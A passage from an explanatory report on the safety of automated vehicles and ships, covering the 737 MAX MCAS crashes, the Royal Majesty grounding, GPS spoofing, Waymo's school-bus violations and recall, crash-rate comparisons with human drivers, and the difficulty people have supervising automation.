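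The analysts would use this scenario to derive a new requirement that the ship must not return to its route until its sensors have shown that the ferry is past and clear. Losing track of the ferry would not count. A part-by-part analysis might have missed the need for this requirement, because no part failed. Road vehicles can have similar flaws in perception. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 discarded the history of her movement whenever it reclassified her.

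STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The four rows prompt analysts to consider every command in the same way, but the list of possible causes is open-ended. Analysts still have to think of the squall themselves, so STPA doesn't remove the limit on foresight that underlies the first premise.

### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

A wrong specification helped cause two airliner crashes. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

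On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it with the switches on their control columns, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after they released the switches. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. In March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

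The sensors gave false readings, but MCAS did what Boeing had specified for a high reading. The specification did not require a check on whether the reading was plausible. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so a false reading could do more harm than under the original design.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within seconds. On that basis, Boeing rated the hazard low enough to permit a design with a single sensor. Indonesian and American investigators later criticised the assumption because Boeing had taken too little account of the other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off.

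But crews can sometimes save the aircraft. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, got the same false reading, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The case is strong evidence for the second premise. It also supports the claim that people can correct such faults, though two of the three crews did not save their aircraft.

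Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Staying off is the safest response because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right. The software acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A similar failure developed over a day and a half aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About an hour into the voyage, the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna came loose. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the receiver then switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from its compass heading and speed through the water, without accounting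 for wind and current.

The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed the letters "DR" in small type. It kept sending positions to the autopilot in the usual format, and the autopilot did not check the part of the message that marked them as estimates. The autopilot steered accurately along a line that drifted away from the real route.

As a safeguard, it compared the receiver's position with its own estimate and would raise an alarm if the two diverged. But both estimates now depended on the same compass and speed log, so they drifted together and continued to match. In the earlier formula, β had risen from a small number to almost 1 when the cable came loose.

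The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, 17 nautical miles off course. No one was hurt. The error had grown by about half a mile an hour, too slowly to look strange on a display.

The NTSB blamed the bridge system's design, the company's training and the officers' overreliance on automation. The officers had a second radio-navigation system that could have revealed the error, and they missed buoys that should have warned them. The grounding therefore had both technical and human causes, since a cable fault led to the error, the equipment's design concealed it, and the officers did not catch it.

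### False satellite positions

Other people can now cause the same problem on purpose. A transmitter can jam satellite navigation by masking the weak signals with noise, leaving the receiver with no position, and the receiver may report the loss. Spoofing is harder to notice because the transmitter sends counterfeit signals, and the receiver uses them to calculate a position that looks valid.

In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated GPS spoofing, with permission, on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. From on board, the researchers transmitted false signals slightly stronger than the real ones, which made the yacht appear to drift from its track. The crew's corrections took the yacht off its real course, but the chart display showed it back on track and no alarm sounded.

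The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how often interference causes accidents. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah after tracking data had shown it jumping between impossible positions. Commercial maritime analysts attributed the grounding to interference. Their explanation fits the data but is weaker evidence than a full investigation like the NTSB's into the *Royal Majesty*.

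A false position also spreads to other ships. Most large ships broadcast their position by radio to help avoid collisions, so a spoofed ship may appear in the wrong place on nearby ships' screens. If a collision-avoidance program gives more weight to those broadcasts than to its own ship's radar, it may steer to avoid a ship that isn't there.

Although the interference comes from outside, a design is arguably also faulty if it steers by the signal without comparing it with radar, depth or the coastline. An officer who takes a bearing on a lighthouse has evidence that a spoofer cannot alter, but a supervisor ashore who sees only the ship's reported position has no such check.

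### How a software release made cars pass school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing near children who were getting off.

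Waymo explained the fault behind such incidents in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved to clear the path.

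Keeping out of a bus's way and improving predictions are both usually sensible, but here their interaction caused harm, which makes this a good example of a systemic failure. In STPA terms, the car ended its stop too soon.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if a failure is new, the earlier miles were apparently driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 18 million more between mid-September and 17 November, when the correction was completed.

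Koopman's point applies most strongly to the parts of the program that changed. Most of a release may be old code, so evidence about braking for a parked car probably still applies. But developers cannot always tell which behaviour a change will affect. Waymo's engineers, for example, had altered a prediction method, not a rule about buses. Under the MASS Code, the IMO Maritime Safety Committee wants a ship's owner to re-evaluate the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship will work, after a software change.

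### Violations after the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | The Atlanta incident, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more Austin school buses |
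| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the correction worked |

The recall was a legal step covering a correction that Waymo had already installed, so no car went to a garage. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from before 15 November, and reported no collisions.

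The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted more violations than Waymo's 12. In November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 violations the district had documented. By mid-January the district's count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), although a later Reuters report, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), gave six. The counts aren't directly comparable, because a bus camera records every illegal pass in view, while Waymo's 12 are only the citations it traced to one flaw.

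Some violations that looked like failures of Waymo's corrective update may have involved cars that had not yet received it. Waymo told the district on 5 November that the update was in place, and the district replied that five more violations had followed. But the installation took until 17 November.

Violations in December, January and March need another explanation. In early December Waymo tested two of its cars with seven of the district's buses for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three violations followed. Hafezizadeh also said some cars did not stop at all. The fault in the recall affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, so a car that never slowed down probably had a different problem. The violation on 12 January had yet another cause, since it followed a remote assistant's wrong answer about the bus's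 signals.

Investigators added the 25 March incident to the existing case (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives no probable cause. When the board opened the investigation, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the result in early 2027 (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

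NHTSA's recall query was still open in early December 2026. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out why. The query is not a finding that the correction failed. The filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

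Without the total number of incidents, "a majority" is hard to interpret because the period after the correction was much longer than the one before. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the correction and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8, so the correction would have helped without solving the problem. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation.

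### Human drivers and shared software

People also pass school buses illegally, and in far greater numbers. School Transportation News reports that drivers in Austin do so a little over 7,000 times a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its current cameras. Waymo told CBS News that it performed better around school buses than human drivers did, but Koopman roughly estimated that it performed perhaps ten times worse.

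Both claims depend on how often Waymo cars meet stopped buses. Between August and mid-January, roughly half a school year, one would expect about 3,500 violations by all drivers. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of that. If its cars made up 0.7% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, they did about as well as the average driver. Koopman's estimate implies that the share was closer to 0.07%, while Waymo's claim requires it to be above 0.7%. Neither the number of violations nor the fleet's total mileage is enough to tell which is right.

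Illegal passes do not all carry the same risk. Waymo argues in its NHTSA filing that its cars' sensors could still detect people as the cars passed a school bus, whereas a human driver who misses the flashing lights may also miss a child. Still, Reuters reports that one car in Austin drove on while a student was crossing the street.

People also disagree about whether to count Waymo's fleet as one driver or thousands. Twenty-four violations are few for the whole fleet. But the cars share their software, and Koopman observes that a person who broke the school-bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. Counting each car separately makes sense for comparing total harm, but treating the software as a single driver makes more sense for deciding whether a particular way of driving is fit for the road.

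Shared software also changes how errors cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has an independent 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. There will be about ten mistakes that day, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 cars share a program that has a 1% chance each day of making all of them err. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but most days will have none and about one day in 100 will have 1,000. An event that makes many vehicles or several safeguards fail at the same time is called a common-cause event. A hospital or a team of supervisors that could cope with ten incidents every day might not cope with 1,000 at once.

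The same connection makes correction much faster. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any road safety campaign could retrain 3,000 people. A company can also restrict where its cars drive before it has a permanent fix. In 2026 Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, while Waymo was still developing the full fix. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) put the number of cars at nearly 3,800. According to another NHTSA notice, when Waymo recalled cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones, it restricted motorway driving in the meantime.

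This is a good reply to the claim that faults in automation are worse than human mistakes simply because they spread. But the ability to correct a fleet is useful only if the operator uses it. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours until the cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused, as Shepardson reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Stopping would have removed the risk quickly, at the cost of several hours' business a day.

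Someone also has to notice the fault. Waymo's own monitoring detected an event on 22 September, but its engineers did not identify the underlying behaviour until October, after they saw such events becoming more frequent. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the cameras on the city's buses. In Atlanta, a violation became known only if somebody happened to see it.

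## Do vehicles and ships have fewer accidents when no person is in control?

A fleet can have faults like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses and still crash less often than human drivers. Most of the evidence on this comes from Waymo's cars. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five US urban areas. It compares their number of crashes with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

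| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the figure for human drivers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

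Waymo's advantage is proportionally greatest in single-vehicle crashes, with 2 injury crashes against an expected 72. It is almost as great in crashes between vehicles at junctions, with 15 against 404. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. The advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169.

The newest peer-reviewed study of this kind, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer junction crashes. Waymo's mileage has since grown almost fivefold and the reductions are about as large, so the early results are unlikely to be due to luck.

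### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, so it leaves out motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent on dense city streets.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.6 to 3.8 crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

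Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A Waymo car that hits a human-driven car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's total, so the rate for human drivers should also count vehicles. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

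The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, which research on insurance claims over about 25 million miles partly accounts for. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

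### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used Waymo's mileage but built their own human benchmark and chose which crashes to count. They have submitted the study to a journal.

The researchers' main difficulty was that driverless-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contact, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. They therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the vehicle. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

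The researchers started with 1,692 records from all companies for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving and events that were not crashes. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 to be possibly reportable. Waymo cars without a driver accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

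Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The sorting affects the answer here. The researchers excluded 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor to report. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 139 of them (45%) were counted. Across all companies, the police had some involvement in 16% of the excluded incidents. Counting that share of the 308 would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate.

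In San Francisco, the estimated safety advantage of Waymo's cars depends on the benchmark used for human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, whereas the IIHS figure is an average for a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate on Waymo's figures and about 76% lower on the IIHS figures.

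Some results depend on very few crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. The rate for crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because the mileage data do not separate roads by speed limit.

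### Empty cars and distant helpers

A car with nobody inside has no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars lowered the injury rate in the more severe crashes of all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in injury rates.

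They probably explain much less of Waymo's overall advantage. Waymo argues that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as that in injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic.

Waymo's record also includes human help from remote staff, whom its cars can contact in confusing situations. The company says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash statistics measure the whole service, which combines software, remote staff and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. They don't show how many crashes the staff prevented or caused, or how the software would have done without them.

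A comparison with human drivers also doesn't directly test whether supervisors prevent more accidents than they cause. A direct test would require crash rates for the same cars with and without a supervisor. Waymo's supervised cars had 25 possibly reportable crashes during the IIHS study period, but Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without a driver.

Even so, a rough calculation suggests that a supervisor in a Waymo car would have little left to prevent. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or about one crash per 5 million miles. A supervisor who prevented all of these crashes but no others would still do harm overall if they caused more than one crash per 5 million miles. An alert person might also avoid some crashes that other drivers start, so a supervisor could probably cause more crashes than this before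 doing harm overall.

### Other fleets

No other driverless operator publishes the mileage needed for the same calculation, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without mileage, a high crash count may only mean that a fleet drives a lot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 US automated-driving incidents that caused injury or property damage in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. But Waymo, which filed most of the reports, roughly tripled its driverless mileage between those years. NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so the two counts don't cover quite the same events.

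Crash rates are also unreliable when the crashes and miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles with about 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers. The autonomous miles are all from California, but the incidents are from several jurisdictions and include near misses. The human figure also counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. The paper urges caution about the comparison.

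Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a human benchmark of one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate in the IIHS study. Cruise's benchmark came from monitored everyday driving and included many crashes that are never reported to the police. It also relied on assumptions that made ride-hail drivers look worse than they were.

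Tesla publishes the distance between collisions for cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system whose driver must watch the road throughout. These figures are therefore mostly evidence of how safely a person and the system drive together, not how safely the system drives alone. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports that US regulators receive, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla cars can also transmit crash data automatically, so the company learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about.

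Such a system can appear to prevent crashes simply because drivers use it mostly on safer roads. Suppose everyone has one crash per million miles on motorways and four in towns, with or without the system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on motorways, drivers using it will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. Average drivers, who split their miles equally between motorways and towns, will have 2.5. The rate with the system is 48% lower, even though the system prevents no crashes.

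Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, is closer to Waymo's. It has since run some cars with no one on board supervising. A fair comparison would need the miles driven with and without a supervisor on board, and crash descriptions detailed enough to sort the crashes as the IIHS did.

To include companies that don't publish mileage, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts of crashes, then compared the results with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share for driverless cars. The model's classification of crash types agreed with the companies' structured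 data only 74% of the time, although Jang's checks suggest that its errors don't explain the single-vehicle result.

In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The pattern also appeared when Waymo's cars were excluded, but the estimate had a wide interval. Driverless cars were stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. This may mean that other drivers hit cars that were waiting sensibly, or that driverless cars stop where other drivers don't expect them to.

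These findings don't give a crash rate. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes just because it has many crashes of other kinds. Jang also found that companies tow driverless cars for reasons unrelated to damage, such as being unable to restart the software. Reports listed 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, so towing is a poor measure of severity for these fleets.

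### Why deaths are harder to compare

In the data on human drivers that Teoh and colleagues used, about 68 vehicles were in nonfatal injury crashes for every vehicle in a fatal one. A fleet with the same mix of crash severity would therefore need about 68 times as many miles to record a given number of fatal crashes as to record the same number of nonfatal injury crashes.

A fleet with no deaths can still give an upper limit on its death rate. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

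e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

At any higher rate, a record with no deaths would occur less than 5% of the time.

NHTSA's early estimates for 2025 put the US rate at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles, without a death before this limit fell to the national rate. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* uses, it would need about 224 million. Either distance would support only the claim that the fleet is no worse than average, and showing that it is slightly better would take far more driving.

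The 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crashes. That result is consistent with a rate of up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (4,895 crashes over 222 billion miles). At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and about a third of such fleets would have none.

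Waymo has now driven about 271 million miles, but the simple formula, which assumes no fatal crashes, no longer applies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but benchmarks count every vehicle in a crash, whoever was at fault. With one fatal crash the upper limit is about 4.7 / *N*, and with two it is about 6.3 / *N*. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 570 million miles to reach the limit that a fleet with none reaches at 273 million.

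Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately. It expects its cars to reduce deaths because they eliminate speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. The low rate of serious injuries makes this plausible. That rate is weaker evidence about very rare failures, such as a software error that affects a whole fleet at once, because a fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles before one occurs.

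### What would a human driver have done in Santa Monica?

Companies sometimes defend a single crash by arguing that a human driver would have done worse. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past a 15-mph zone. It braked before hitting her, and she had minor injuries.

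Waymo said afterwards that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict, which Waymo calls NIEON.

If Waymo's car and an attentive person would both brake at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's claim requires the car to have started braking roughly 0.3 seconds sooner than the person would have. At that rate, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. Braking that much sooner is plausible for a machine that monitors every direction all the time.

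But the human driver in the model was also going 17 mph. At 10 mph, the same driver would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance, even with the slower human reaction. So critics can accept Waymo's figures for reaction time and still argue that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, after seeing a school, a queue of cars and children getting out.

NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The NTSB's preliminary account does not identify a probable cause. Many human drivers would not have slowed to 10 mph either, and some would have been looking at a phone. Comparing crash rates avoids having to choose which hypothetical driver to judge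 the car against, because the rates are based on real crashes.

### The claim that people cause 94% of crashes

Supporters of automation often say that human error causes about 94% of road crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA summary by Santokh Singh, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and identified a "critical reason" for each, usually the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes.

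Singh warned that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. Suppose a driver comes round a bend, sees a stopped lorry too late and hits it. Seeing the lorry too late would probably be the critical reason, even if the road was icy and the warning sign had fallen down. Clearing the ice or replacing the sign might have prevented the crash just as well as a better driver.

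The 94% figure also doesn't account for the mistakes a machine would make in the driver's place. In 2020, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the IIHS used the same survey to estimate that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never becoming incapacitated. To prevent more, the cars would also have to make safer choices, for example about speed, even when passengers were in a hurry.

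Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much larger than a third, perhaps partly because its cars keep to speed limits. So the survey doesn't establish a minimum or maximum benefit. Researchers need actual driving, or a good model of it, to find out how many human errors disappear and how many machine errors replace them.

### The same claim at sea

A similar claim about shipping is that human error causes 75% to 96% of accidents. Anita Rothblum of the U.S. Coast Guard gave this range in *Human Error and Marine Safety* (2000), and the insurer Allianz later helped to spread it. Rothblum wrote that the errors caused the accidents "at least in part". Her range also combined older studies of different kinds of accident, so it is not a single estimate for all accidents. The 75% was for fires, explosions and ships striking fixed objects, and the 96% was the top of a range for collisions.

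In *Searching for the Origins of the Myth* (2021), the maritime safety researcher Krzysztof Wróbel traced the citations behind a related figure of 80% and found that it was poorly supported. People may still contribute to many accidents at sea. They design and maintain ships and do most of the work on board, so an investigator who looks for a human contribution will usually find one.

Some writers on autonomy nevertheless expect removing the crew to remove human error. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, describe AI as a way of "eliminating human error" in dangerous settings. They also argue that if autonomous vehicles are clearly shown to be safe enough, it is hard to see what ethical barrier to using them would remain. This conditional claim is reasonable, but automation shifts some errors from the crew to programmers,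 maintenance staff and operators ashore. One Sea's *Autonomous Ships and Safety at Sea*, a white paper from an industry alliance, reports that insurers think many of the risks they cover involve people and might disappear with the crew, but that new risks could appear that are hard to quantify.

### Past accidents replayed without a crew

No fleet of crewless cargo ships has sailed far enough for researchers to calculate a crash rate, as they can for Waymo's cars, so they have had to reason from accidents on crewed ships. In *Towards the Assessment of Potential Impact of Unmanned Vessels on Maritime Transportation Safety* (2017), Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala examined 100 accident reports. For each one, they asked whether the accident would have been more or less likely if the ship had been unmanned, and then whether its consequences would have been better or worse.

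They concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less frequent, since many of them began with mistakes on the bridge. But other accidents, especially fires and structural failures, could have much worse consequences. On a crewed ship, a sailor may smell smoke, close a ventilation duct and cool the deck above a fire. An unmanned ship has only its built-in detectors and extinguishers, and help may be a day away.

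The study is good evidence that accident frequency and damage can move in opposite directions. It is less useful for estimating an overall accident rate, because the researchers had to judge what an imaginary ship would have done. The reports also covered only accidents involving crewed ships, so they left out accidents that crews had prevented and any new kind that automation might cause.

Later statistical work separates the loss of ships from the loss of lives. *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) used casualty records to estimate where removing crews could save the most lives, and smaller cargo ships looked the most promising. Part of this benefit does not require better navigation, because there is no crew on board to be killed. For example, a fleet might lose two ships a year with five deaths on each. Without crews, it would have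 no deaths on board even if it lost four ships a year. Its accidents could still kill people on other vessels, which matters most in busy waters and near passenger ships.

### The accidents that people prevent

Accident records include people's failures but leave out most of their successes. For example, the equipment on a fleet of ships might develop 1,000 dangerous faults in a year. If officers corrected 990 of them and responded wrongly to the other ten, which ended in accidents, investigators could truthfully report human error in 100% of the accidents, even though the officers had prevented 99% of the accidents that the faults would otherwise have caused.

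When a person prevents an accident, there is usually no accident report. The Lion Air crew who switched off the 737 MAX's stabiliser motor landed safely, and their flight became well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. A ship's officer who sees a fishing boat early and turns away may not write anything down.

Test drivers' takeovers are an exception, because the company records them and can simulate what would have happened without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports such simulations for about 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Arizona in 2019, nearly all with a trained person behind the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts, and another 29 happened only in the simulations. If the simulations were right, the test drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

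This is one of the few direct estimates of what supervisors contribute, and it supports keeping them, at least with the software of that time. Most of the contacts would have been minor, and the result depends on Waymo's model of how other road users would have reacted. The supervisors had also trained for the job, and Waymo paid them to watch the car.

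## How well do people watch automation and take over from it?

The record of Waymo's test drivers suggests that trained supervisors can prevent more accidents than they cause. But most car owners have no such training, and psychologists have long suspected that people supervise a machine less well as it improves.

### What automation leaves to people

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which probably include the hardest ones, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

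Automation makes these tasks harder by taking away practice. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the computer may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also tends to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

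Operators who only watch also know less about the current situation. According to Bainbridge, operators in manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who answers an alarm has to act without that preparation. A ship's officer who has been steering for an hour knows which fishing boat keeps changing course, but one who has just woken up sees only where the boats are now.

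Checking the computer is difficult for a different reason. A company installs it because it does the job better than the operator who then has to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

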